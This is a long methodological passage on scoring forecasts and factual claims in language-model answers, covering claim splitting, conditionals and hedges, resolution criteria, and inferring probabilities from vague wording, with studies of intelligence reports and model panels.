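Repeated forecasts need the same filter. A prediction that the crown will fall counts once even if it appears in both the opening and the conclusion of an answer, because counting it twice would give that event double weight. But if the opening uses "probably" and the conclusion uses "will", the annotator should keep both wordings, because the difference affects how confident a reader takes the text to be.

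### How much context a claim needs

A claim with too little context can match evidence about something else. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. A claim that "Ann Jansson" won a medal at the European Athletics Championships may look true because it is true of another person with that name. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. If the claim also included her date of birth and her club, it would be harder to confirm, because few sources on her career mention all these details.

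Gunjal and Durrett therefore want a claim to mean the same thing alone as it does in its original context. Among the rewrites that achieve this, the annotator should pick the one that the most documents would support. Their method first asks a model whether several people or things share the name in the claim, and if so, which kind of detail (such as profession or birth year) would tell them apart. It then adds only that detail to the claim.

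They also tested how often adding too much context makes a supported claim appear unsupported. They split 812 claims from ChatGPT answers into atomic facts, then had a model add context to each fact. For rewrites that contained more than one fact, they generated an article that supported the original fact but left out one of the added details. A simple prompt for adding context turned 13.4% of all claims from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% for SAFE's more restrictive prompt. When they checked these cases by hand, they found the added context excessive in 72.5% of those from the simple prompt and 43.8% of those from SAFE's, or about 9.7% and 1.7% of all claims. Because the articles were artificial, these figures show how often a rewrite could fail, which is probably more often than it does in practice.

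*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) avoids part of this problem by giving the checker both the short claim and its expanded version. The checker judges only the short claim and uses the added context to interpret it. This would also work well for forecasts. To judge "importers will suffer first", the checker needs the context that the passage is about Norland's currency, but it shouldn't mark the forecast wrong because of an error in that context.

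### When splitting makes checking worse

Splitting has had mixed results in fact-checking, even though a short claim is easier to look up. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each claim into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a reason. Splitting improved accuracy only when each part came with its own evidence, and sometimes made the results worse when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim.

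The rule for combining the parts can also cause errors. Many systems accept a sentence only if they accept every claim in it. If a checker using this rule wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, independently each time, it will reject 26% of entirely true passages with 10 claims and 60% of those with 30.

The best claim size also depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the checking models tested didn't perform best on fully atomic claims and describes a small model that learns when to keep splitting.

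### Newer ways to split

In 2026, several groups tried to get the benefits of small claims without losing context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches details such as times and places as qualifiers. The sentence about rates might become "Norland's central bank, raised, interest rates", with the qualifiers "time: January" and "new level: 9%". The checker receives the whole fact but marks each part separately, so the result is again 2 out of 3, and the marks show that the error is in the level.

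On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. Counting each fact and its qualifiers as one unit increased TriQua's error to 9.2 points. But the human scores came from FActScore, which counts atomic facts, so a method that counts small units has an advantage in this test.

On a separate test with short claims and ready-made evidence, Liu and colleagues got better results without splitting. With one model, the overall F1 score was 87.6% for whole claims and 83.5% for TriQua. With a larger model, the gap was only 0.3 points. They note a similar result in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025), which found that splitting errors can outweigh the benefit when the checker is strong and the claim is short.

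*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only complicated sentences. A program draws a network of the people, things and dates in a sentence, with a link between any two that the sentence connects. If the network is in one piece and no two items are more than three links apart, a model checks the whole sentence at once. Otherwise the model checks each link. If it can't settle some of the links, it rewrites them as fuller claims and searches again.

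With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck checked about 17.5 sentences per answer and made 26 model calls, while SAFE checked 94 claims and made 125 calls. The evidence that ElementCheck is also more accurate is weaker. On 2,468 sentences that both methods covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at telling supported sentences from the rest (73.8% and 74.4% balanced accuracy, which gives each group equal weight). ElementCheck was better when it also had to separate false sentences from those without enough evidence (57.1% against 51.8%). Using the network to choose sentences contributed little, since choosing the same number at random gave almost the same accuracy.

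Another approach is to train the splitter. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The model finds the checkable part of a sentence, adds missing context, and lists relations such as cause, negation and attribution before writing the claims. Training rewards output in the right format, claims that lead a checker to the right verdict, and claims that another model rates as good.

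The trained model reached a macro F1 of 71.8%, compared with 69.8% for VeriScore's prompt and 65.5% for FActScore's, both run on the same base model. It made 8.1 claims per input on average, about as many as VeriScore's prompt (8.3) and far fewer than FActScore's (22.9). The gain over VeriScore is modest and may not carry over to other checkers, since the training rewards claims that suit one particular checker. The step that lists relations is probably the most useful part for forecasts, because it helps preserve causes and attributions.

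A splitter can also hide errors by correcting them. If a passage misstates Norland's rate, the model may write the correct 8.5% in the claim, and the checker will then approve a sentence that was wrong. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses a prompt to try to prevent this, telling the model to copy each claim exactly, "even if it appears implausible, incorrect, or contradictory". The paper doesn't test the prompt separately, so its effect is unknown. Exact copying also leaves it unclear what words like "it" and "the bank" refer to. An annotator can instead store the original words next to a rewritten claim and compare all numbers, names and dates.

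The same precaution matters for forecasts if the text is split after the outcome is known. A model exposed to news of a June default may change "Norland could struggle with its debts" to "Norland will default by June", attributing to the writer a forecast that the text doesn't contain.

### What is different about forecasts

#### Joint predictions

The probability that two things both happen is never higher than the probability of either one:

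P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Suppose a reader gives a 0.8 chance that the crown will keep falling and a 0.9 chance that the IMF talks will be under way by summer. The chance of both is between 0.7 and 0.8, and is 0.72 if the events are independent. The gap between the chance of each event and the chance of all of them grows with the number of events. If a scenario has five independent steps, each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all five happen is about 0.59.

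An annotator therefore has to choose the unit before anyone assigns a probability. If a reader gives 0.8 to a joint prediction, each part must have a probability of at least 0.8, but the exact values are unknown. Copying 0.8 to both parts would usually understate the confidence the text expresses in each. The choice of unit also changes the Brier score, because it changes both the probabilities and the number of predictions in the average.

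"And" often just joins forecasts that an annotator can separate. But in "the bank will cut rates and the crown will still rise", the writer is mainly predicting that the two events will happen together. "Either the bank will raise rates or the crown will hit a record low" shouldn't be split at all, because the writer hasn't predicted either event on its own.

#### Conditions

Probabilities show why a conditional has to stay whole. Take the earlier example, "if the talks fail, the crown will lose another tenth of its value", and suppose a reader thinks that the talks have a 20% chance of failing, and that the crown has a 70% chance of losing a tenth if they fail and a 10% chance if they don't. Different ways of writing the claim then give very different probabilities:

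| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| If the talks fail, the crown will lose a tenth (scored only if they fail) | 0.70 |
| The talks will fail and the crown will lose a tenth | 0.14 |
| The crown will lose a tenth | 0.22 |
| Either the talks won't fail or the crown will lose a tenth | 0.94 |

Only the 0.70 matches what the writer said. The 0.94 comes from the usual reading of "if" in formal logic, which makes the whole statement true whenever the condition is false. Under that rule, a model could easily score well by attaching forecasts to conditions that will almost certainly not occur.

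Some automatic splitters would separate the condition from the forecast. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a program that classes a claim as not atomic if it contains an adverbial clause, such as one with "if" or "because", and then splits it there. The program would probably split the sentence above into the claim that the talks fail and the claim that the crown loses a tenth.

Tran and colleagues also check that every name, date and number in the original appears in at least one of the claims. This check is worth keeping because losing a single detail can reverse the verdict. An annotator who works with forecasts could check for conditions and hedges too.

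#### Hedges

Rewriting "the crown will probably keep falling" as "the crown will keep falling" makes the forecast sound more certain than it was. The annotator should keep each hedge with the claim it qualifies. In the Norland passage, "probably" applies to the crown's fall but not to the end of the peg.

It can be hard to tell how much of a sentence a hedge covers. In "the crown will probably keep falling, which will push up prices", the writer seems sure that a further fall would raise prices, but less sure that the crown will fall. The annotator can split this into two claims, "the crown will probably keep falling" and "if the crown keeps falling, prices will rise".

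A format like TriQua's could store a hedge as a qualifier, but the hedge shouldn't count as a separate unit in the score. "Probably" expresses how likely an event is, and nobody can check whether the word is true on its own.

#### Causes

"The rate increase will push small firms into bankruptcy" implies that small firms will go bankrupt and that the increase will cause this. If no small firms go bankrupt, the forecast is wrong. If some do, it may still be wrong, because they might have failed without the increase.

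An annotator can score the bankruptcies as an ordinary prediction, but should record the causal link as a separate claim. Judging that claim requires evidence about what would have happened without the increase, such as a comparison with similar firms that had no debt. Without such evidence, the annotator should leave the link out of the score. Counting it as correct because both events happened would reward any explanation that sounds plausible.

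### Choosing a size and checking the split

The right size depends on what the score is for:

| Purpose | What to count |
|---|---|
| Finding out which detail is wrong | Each basic fact and each qualifier |
| Comparing the factual precision of several models | Claims from one fixed splitter, without repeats or filler, with the number of claims reported too |
| Deciding whether a passage contains any error | Whole sentences, with only the complicated ones split |
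| Scoring forecasts | The smallest part with its own event and probability, with its date, condition and hedge attached |

Whatever the size, two questions show whether a split has changed the meaning:

1. Could the original be true while one of the claims is false? If so, the split has added something.
2. Could all the claims be true while the original is false? If so, the split has lost something.

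Most automatic tests, including DecompScore, cover only the first question. Checking the second catches errors that are easy to miss. Suppose Norland's central bank raised rates to 8.5% in January and to 9% in March. The statement "the bank raised rates to 9% in January" is false, but splitting it into "the bank raised rates in January" and "the bank raised rates to 9%" gives two true statements. The split drops the claim that the date and the level belong to the same increase. Writing "the January increase took rates to 9%" keeps that claim.

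For a forecast, the annotator should also ask whether the probability of the whole can be calculated from the probabilities of the parts. The annotator can therefore separate (e) and (f) by writing (e) as "Norland's government will be in talks with the IMF by summer" and (f) as "if those talks are under way by summer, the government will be negotiating from a weak position". If a reader gives these claims probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the original sentence has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If nobody can agree on what a weak position is, the annotator can drop (f) and still score (e).

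## Fixing the event and the probability the text implies

With (f) removed, commitment (e) reads "Norland's government will be in talks with the IMF by summer". Two people could still disagree about whether it came true, because they might count different meetings as talks or start the summer on different days. They might also disagree about how confident the sentence sounds. An annotator therefore has to write down the exact event and the probability the text implies before anyone looks up what happened.

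The order matters because vague words are easy to reinterpret. Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 0.8 to (c), the crown's fall, and the crown then loses 2% of its value. The squared error is 0.04 if any fall counts, but 0.64 if only a fall of at least 5% counts. An annotator who already knows the exchange rate can pick either reading, perhaps without noticing. Words for confidence can also be reinterpreted. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, expected forecasters to remember "fair chance" as a low probability when the event didn't happen and as a high one when it did.

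### Writing resolution criteria

Resolution criteria should cover five things:

- **Event:** what has to happen, with a definition of any word that two people might read differently.
- **Threshold:** how much of it has to happen.
- **Deadline:** the last day that counts, and the starting point for any comparison.
- **Sources:** who decides, and which source wins if two conflict.
- **Exceptions:** what to do if a condition fails, a source stops publishing, or the question no longer makes sense.

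Stastny and Lehner (2018) provide a good model in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They turned forecasts in US intelligence reports into questions for a prediction market, where intelligence staff traded points on the answers. Because the reports are secret, Stastny and Lehner illustrate the method with an invented passage, which warns that Country X will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence" over the next year and that one armed group might confront another.

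The question is whether there will be a lethal confrontation between the two groups before 1 January 2014. The criteria require at least 100 deaths within one week, with at least ten on each side. They also define who belongs to each group, and define "before" a date as up to the last second of the previous day, US Eastern Time. The market's administrators relied mainly on BBC News, Reuters and The Economist, or on at least two independent reports. They could send a disputed case to outside experts or declare the question void.

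For an implicit prediction, the annotator should also record when the text was written, since the meaning of "by summer" or "soon" depends on that date. If the text gives no exact deadline, using one rule for the whole project is better than deciding case by case. For example, the annotator might always read "soon" as "within six months".

A conditional prediction needs criteria for both of its parts. For "if the talks fail, the crown will lose another tenth of its value", the annotator has to define failure, set a deadline for it, and choose the date from which to measure the crown's loss. If the talks don't fail by the deadline, the annotator voids the prediction. Lehner and colleagues excluded conditional forecasts from the start, as did Mandel and Barnes, who classed 15% of the judgements in the intelligence reports they studied as conditional. Excluding conditionals keeps the work simple,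 but it would discard many of the predictions in a chatbot's answer that uses "if" often.

Some exceptions are easy to overlook. For example, the government might sign an agreement with the IMF in May, and the talks would be over by summer. Then (e) would be literally false, even though the writer was right that the government would turn to the IMF. The annotator can count (e) as true or false in this case, but has to decide in advance.

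### A faithful question or a precise one

Suppose a model wrote the Norland passage on 10 February 2026. The table gives two versions of each forecast, one close to the text and one that is easier to settle.

| Commitment | Faithful question | Precise question | What the precise question adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c) | Will the crown keep falling through the spring? | At the central bank's official rate, will a crown buy at least 1% fewer euros on 29 May than on 27 February? | The euro, the 1%, and a comparison of two days only |
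| (d) | Will importers suffer first? | Will importers' profits fall by 10% in an earlier quarter than those of any other industry? | Profits, the 10%, and a list of industries |
| (e) | Will the government be in talks with the IMF by summer? | Will the IMF or the finance ministry confirm by 21 June that they are negotiating a loan? | A loan, a public statement, and an exact date |

One way to judge a precise question is to ask whether a answer of no would make it fair to tell the writer that the forecast was wrong. For (c) it would, because someone who predicts that a currency will keep falling should expect it to lose at least 1% in three months. For (e) it probably would too. The loan is an addition, but without it the IMF's regular consultations with its members might count as talks, and the forecast would be almost sure to come true.

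Scoring (d) wouldn't be fair, because the writer could reply that importers suffered by losing customers, or that ten of them closed, and nothing in the passage rules out either reading. The annotator should list (d) as an unscorable forecast and report how many such forecasts the text contains. Otherwise a model that writes vaguely will be judged only on its few clear sentences.

The reader also has to assign the probability to the precise event, because a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Someone who puts "the crown will keep falling" at 0.8 might put a fall of at least 1% at 0.75 and a fall of at least 10% at 0.3. Using 0.8 for the 10% fall would make the writer look overconfident about something they never claimed.

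But to get from 0.8 to 0.3, the reader needs to know how far currencies usually fall, and the passage doesn't give that information. A precise question therefore makes the outcome easier to settle, but the implied probability becomes harder to infer because the text is still vague.

### Two studies that inferred probabilities from reports

#### Keeping the original wording

Lehner and colleagues chose faithful questions. They took 14 documents on international politics: nine forecasts from Stratfor, a private intelligence company, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two declassified US National Intelligence Estimates. They then followed four steps:

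1. Extract every unconditional forecast and keep its wording, however vague. This gave 237 events. If a document gave no time frame, they added one.
2. Give the list and the document to at least three experienced readers. Each reader writes down the probability that the document implies for each event, ignoring personal beliefs, or declines to answer. The average is the implied probability.
3. Give the events, without the document or the probabilities, to at least two raters, who research independently whether each event happened.
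4. Score the probabilities like any others.

The readers agreed fairly well. For the 201 events that all three main readers rated, the intraclass correlation was 0.70, where 1 means exact agreement. But some readers gave consistently higher probabilities than others, and the two furthest apart averaged 0.71 and 0.62. If different people read different texts, a gap like this could make one text look more confident than another.

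The vague wording caused more trouble when raters judged outcomes. They produced a usable verdict on only 187 of the 237 events, and when two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. One of the National Intelligence Estimates described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Although the method was designed to stay close to the text, the list of events turned this intention into a forecast that Turkey would eliminate the haven. The three readers put the probability at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and the two raters disagreed about whether it had happened.

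For the 187 settled events, the implied probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.11 on average, which is fairly good calibration. The mean absolute error, the average distance between the probability and the outcome, was 0.356, compared with 0.5 for answering 0.5 every time. Lehner and colleagues attribute this high error to the choice of topics, because short political documents mostly discuss events that are likely but far from certain. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a mean absolute error of 0.375 if every forecast were 0.75.

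#### Making most questions precise

Stastny and Lehner used the same idea to compare reports with the prediction market. They drew 99 questions from 41 reports that several agencies wrote together between October 2012 and May 2014. They wrote 71 precisely, as in the example above, and deliberately left the other 28 fuzzy. A fuzzy question from the invented passage would be "Will elements of Group 1 seek to confront Group 2's militia?"

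Five experienced analysts who hadn't written the reports served as readers. For each question, a reader gave four probabilities in this order:

1. The reader's own probability, before reading the report.
2. The probability that the report implied. The instructions were to "consider only what is written in the analytical product".
3. The probability that the report implied in the light of events since its publication.
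4. The reader's own probability again.

The readers had other duties, so none read everything. Sixteen questions had only one reader, 40 had two, 26 had three and 17 had four.

In 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the implied probabilities differed by 0.5 or more. For example, one reader might have put the probability implied by the report at 0.2 and another at 0.7. Stastny and Lehner describe a wide spread as evidence that a report made no meaningful forecast. By that standard, about a quarter of these passages had little to score, although all of them stayed in the analysis.

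The market did better than the reports on both kinds of question:

| Questions | Number | Mean absolute error, reports | Mean absolute error, market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 71 | 0.412 | 0.305 |
| Fuzzy | 28 | 0.427 | 0.300 |
| All | 99 | 0.416 | 0.302 |

Newer information could explain part of the market's lead, because the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports appeared, but it probably doesn't explain most of it. When readers took later events into account, their error fell only to 0.394, and the market's lead was smallest for the questions with the longest delays.

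The error was almost the same for precise and fuzzy questions, though the two kinds came from different passages. The administrators still settled all 28 fuzzy questions, but they used their own discretion, and nobody tested whether a second judge would have agreed.

The reports implied that events were much more likely than they turned out to be:

| Implied probability | Number of questions | Share that happened |
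|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% |

By these figures, only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering 0 to everything would have given a mean absolute error of about 0.18 and easily beaten the market. Mean absolute error has the flaw of rewarding extreme answers. The Brier score doesn't, and the market still scored better on it, with 0.188 against 0.252 (lower is better). But someone who knew the overall frequency and always answered 0.18 would have scored about 0.15, so neither result is impressive.

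The question writers may have caused part of the error by setting thresholds higher than the reports implied, since 100 deaths in a week is a much stronger claim than a greater "risk" of violence. But the thresholds can't explain all of it, because the errors were similar on the fuzzy questions, which kept the reports' wording. Stastny and Lehner found no obvious explanation and suspected that the questions were unusually hard.

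### Whether an inferred probability measures the text

A reader who expects a war may infer a higher probability of war from a report than the text implies. To test for this bias, Stastny and Lehner checked whether each reader's own probability and inferred probability fell on the same side of the average inferred probability for that question. This should happen about half the time if readers' own views have no influence, and it happened in 129 of 211 cases (61%). Stastny and Lehner called the effect small and concluded that the readers had set their own views aside reasonably well.

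Mandel (2019) disagreed in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. Mandel reanalysed the data and found a correlation of 0.52 between readers' own probabilities and the ones they inferred, which is large by the usual standards. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two average Brier scores across the five readers.

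Mandel also criticised the order of the questions. Readers gave their own forecast first, so a reader who had just written down 60% had that number ready for the harder task of inferring one probability from a whole report. The readers' own forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194, about as good as the market's and better than the 0.252 for the forecasts they inferred. Mandel thought the study had compared the market with five analysts outside it and provided little evidence about the reports.

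Lehner and Stastny (2019) pointed out in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that two sets of forecasts about the same events will be correlated anyway. If someone guesses next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies a forecast from a weather website, the two lists will be similar even if the copy is exact, because both are higher in summer.

A fairer test compares one reader's own probabilities with those another reader inferred from the text, since one reader's opinions can't affect another's reading. The correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both sets of probabilities came from the same reader. The difference between the squared correlations (0.185 − 0.068) suggests that readers' own views account for roughly 12% of the variation in the inferred probabilities.

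This is a better test than Mandel's, but the 12% could easily be too low. The five readers were all experienced in intelligence or policy and probably shared many opinions. If they all thought coups were rare, that belief could lower the probabilities they all inferred, and the comparison would count the effect as part of the normal similarity between forecasts. Some of the correlations are also based on as few as 15 questions, and in 5 of 16 comparisons the correlation was higher across readers than within one.

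Lehner and Stastny also argue that the method is meant to score reports as readers understood them. They don't assume that a report has one true implied probability, because an author who writes "fair chance" may have had no number in mind.

The probability a writer has in mind can differ greatly from the one a reader infers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Because the invasion failed, the Joint Chiefs' private estimate has a squared error of 0.09. If Kennedy read "a fair chance" as 70%, the advice he received has a squared error of 0.49.

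For a chatbot's answer, the reader's probability is usually the one that matters, since the user acts on it. But the score then depends on who the readers were, so the report needs to describe them. Leakage is also still a problem, because a vague model can score well if well-informed readers fill the gaps in its text with their own opinions.

An annotator can limit this by asking for the implied probability first and the reader's own opinion second, or by collecting opinions from other people. Replacing the names of countries and people may also help, if the passage still makes sense without them.

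### When the authors supply the numbers

Mandel and Barnes avoided the problem because the analysts they studied had recorded their own probabilities, using a scale of nine values from 0/10 to 10/10. These numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, and the finished versions gave the probabilities only in words.

Even with this help, most of the judgements never reached the main analysis:

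| Stage | Judgements left |
|---|---|
| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a number | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts in the main analysis | 1,514 |

The first step removed the conditional forecasts and the explanations of past or current events. The last step removed 30 forecasts made by teams and 18 with missing data. Among forecasts with numerical probabilities, more were removed for unclear outcomes than for any other reason, and an author's probability does not fix that problem.

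Assigning a probability of 0.5 to the forecasts without numbers and including them raised the Brier score only from 0.074 to 0.097. This test can't show whether words like "could" and "might" carried any information, because a forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

The result also describes what the analysts believed, which may differ from what policymakers understood when they read the finished reports. The closest equivalent for a language model is to ask it for a probability alongside its answer, but readers may likewise infer a different probability from the answer itself.

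### Turning hedges into numbers

#### Fixed word tables

The simplest method is a table that gives each expression a number. In 1964 Sherman Kent, of the US Central Intelligence Agency, published guidelines linking words of probability to numbers. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) describes a table based on a survey of 123 people, in which each word gets the median of their answers. Mandel suggests taking the numbers from the official ranges that US intelligence agencies set for seven levels of probability. An annotator can use the middle of each range.

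A table takes little effort to use, gives the same answer every time, and keeps the annotator's opinion of Norland out of the number. But a single number doesn't show how differently people read a word. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on how people and models express doubt, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The review also reports that people read a word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. "A devaluation is possible" may therefore sound more likely than "a small dip is possible", although the table gives both the same number.

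Tables can also give different probabilities for two wordings of the same forecast. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses average human readings combined from 20 earlier studies, in which "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. Suppose the talks can only succeed or fail. If a text calls them "unlikely to fail", the table gives success a probability 15 points higher than if the text calls them "likely to succeed". An annotator who rewrites negative forecasts as positive ones should therefore look up the original word first.

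Some information is lost when a model expresses a probability in words. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to two, three or seven levels, to imitate common ways of expressing probability in words. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. If a model has information that supports 0.72 rather than 0.65 but writes "likely" in both cases, a reader can't recover the difference, even with a table that converts words to probabilities.

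#### Several human readers

Readers can take the whole passage into account, including a warning at the top or a "probably" two sentences earlier. The two intelligence studies suggest some rules for using them:

- Every reader should rate every prediction, so that a habit of giving high numbers affects all texts equally.
- Readers should be able to decline, because a forced answer to a meaningless forecast looks like any other number.
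- The annotator should keep the individual answers as well as the average, since two readers at 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as two at 0.5.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, keep the disagreement by fitting a curve called a beta distribution to the readers' answers. It has a mean m and a concentration, which is higher when readers agree. With a variance of v between the answers, the concentration is

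κ = m(1 − m)/v − 1

If three readers put (c) at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean is 0.8, the variance is 0.01 and the concentration is 15. If they say 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the mean is the same but the concentration is only 3.

#### A panel of models

Language models can do the reading far more cheaply than people, and recent ones interpret probability words much as people do. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to give a probability for each of 11 expressions, ten times each. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. They also gave nearly the same probabilities as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Newer models haven't always been closer to people, though. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 was closer to human readings than GPT-4.

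The models in the 2026 study read most of the other words as more probable than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The shift may be slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for that is weak. The human averages are decades old, so some of the gap could be because people now use the words differently.

Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the same model to turn the word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5 was 4.5 points away from the original number and Claude Opus 4.5 was 6.6 points away. Four of the 19 models missed by more than 25 points, which is about the error from always answering 50. These were GPT-5.4 nano and the small open models Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B.

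Yeh and colleagues built their panel from three small models of the same families (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B). Each model rated a sentence three times on a scale from 0 to 100. The panel's ratings still had a correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings, probably in part because the prompt included human ratings of common hedges as a guide. The hedge ratings came from the same research project as the test, which may have made the test easier. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a constant error, because a panel that rated every sentence 10 points too high would have the same correlation.

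The human ratings come from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025), for which crowdworkers rated 10,000 hedged answers written by four language models, with five ratings for each answer. On the held-out test sentences, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 183 when asked directly for a confidence score, so it was typically off by about 13.5 points. A much smaller model trained on human ratings was typically off by about 7 points.

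These errors would probably be higher on ordinary text. Tao and colleagues kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for each level of confidence, which left 12,762 of 50,000. This removes careless answers but also honest disagreement about what a sentence means. Only 64 of the 1,622 sentences in the final test set expressed high confidence, so the test provides little evidence of how well either model reads confident prose.

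Knowledge of the outcome can also leak into a model's reading of the text. Petridis and colleagues cite research by Belem and colleagues in which models gave an expression such as "probably" a higher probability when the statement it was attached to agreed with the models' prior knowledge. The effect was much larger than in people. A model exposed to news of the crown's collapse may therefore read "the crown will probably keep falling" as near-certain, so the panel should consist of models that have no web access and whose training data ends before the outcome.

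In the tests by Petridis and colleagues, asking models to explain their numbers made most of them more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models, so it isn't a reliable remedy. In one explanation, GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a probability of 90%. An annotator can catch this kind of mistake by mixing in a few sentences with obvious answers and dropping any model that gets them wrong. Having people estimate the probabilities in a sample of the real passages can also show whether the panel tends to give higher or lower numbers than human readers do.

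### Sentences without a hedge

None of these methods settles what to do with (e), which has no hedge to convert. A plain "will" has at least three reasonable readings:

- **Certainty.** The writer left no room for doubt, so the probability is 1, or very close to it.
- **High confidence.** The writer seems sure, but readers know that forecasts can fail. The probability might be 0.9.
- **Genre convention.** Writers in some genres use "will" for anything they expect, as in a travel guide or a scenario. The word then says little about confidence, and readers might settle on 0.75.

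The choice can reverse the verdict on a model. Suppose an annotator collects 100 unhedged forecasts, and 80 of them come true:

| Reading | Implied probability | Brier score | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 1.00 | 0.200 | Overconfident by 20 points |
| High confidence | 0.90 | 0.170 | Overconfident by 10 points |
| Genre convention | 0.75 | 0.163 | Underconfident by 5 points |

The texts and the outcomes are the same in every row.

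Published methods differ in how they treat sentences without a hedge. Yeh and colleagues tell their panel that such a sentence should score "towards 100". This makes the ratings consistent, but a finding of overconfidence in unhedged text then partly reflects the prompt. The readers in Lehner and colleagues' study had no such instruction, and they rarely treated a forecast as certain. One intelligence estimate stated without a hedge that Syria "continues to provide safe haven" for exiled members of Iraq's former ruling party. Three readers put the probability that this would continue at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.70, an average of 0.85. A hedged forecast in the same document, that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence, got an average of 0.83.

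These are only two sentences, and the readers may have been less sure about Syria because that sentence describes the present and the researchers had extended it to 2009. But the example suggests that experienced readers don't always treat a forecast as certain when the writer leaves out "probably". People who use chatbots may read differently, and the best way to find out is to ask some of them to rate a sample of unhedged forecasts from the kind of text being scored.

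Until such ratings exist, an annotator should score unhedged forecasts as a separate group and report the result for each reading. In the Norland passage, the "probably" in (c) makes the "will" in (e) sound more confident by contrast, but the talks appear in an aside, where writers seldom hedge. An annotator could reasonably choose 0.9 and keep the other two values as alternatives. If the talks never start, the squared error for (e) is 0.81 at 0.9, 1.00 if "will" means certainty, and 0.56 if "will" is only a convention.

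## Settling what happened

The Norland passage now has two claims to check, (a) and (b). It also has two forecasts, (c) and (e), to settle after their deadlines of 29 May and 21 June.

Checking a claim about the present and scoring a forecast both require a search for evidence. A checker has to judge a claim about the present as of the day the writer made it. If Norland's central bank cuts its rate from 9% in April, a claim made in February that "the rate is 9%" is still correct. For a forecast, the checker has to establish whether the event happened before the deadline, which often means confirming that it didn't.

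### Checking claims about the past and present

SAFE and VeriScore judge a claim from the short extracts that Google shows in its results. Newer checkers read whole documents. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, describe an agent that checks long research reports in five steps:

1. Read the whole report to understand the claim in context.
2. Write several search queries that should find different kinds of documents.
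3. Retrieve the documents and summarise each one.
4. Go back to each document with questions about details that the summary left out.
5. If the evidence is still too thin and the budget allows, return to step 2. Otherwise, give a verdict with reasons.

The verdict is "supported", "contradictory" or "inconclusive". The fact-checking agent in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) likewise chooses between "right", "wrong" and "unknown". A third label is useful because a search can find no evidence for a true but obscure claim.

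Huang and colleagues' agent was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on their own benchmark, but the correct labels were hard to establish. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then worked as auditors: an agent challenged the existing label with evidence, and they decided which side had the better argument. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, they had 90.9% of the hidden claims right. Some of that gain probably came from the better agents, but it still suggests that a person should review a model's evidence rather than check claims without it.

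### Settling forecasts with agents

An agent that settles forecasts reads the question and its criteria, searches for news reports and official data, and checks that the evidence comes from an accepted source and falls within the right dates. It then answers yes or no, or annuls the question. Spicer's poor results without web access suggest that it is essential.

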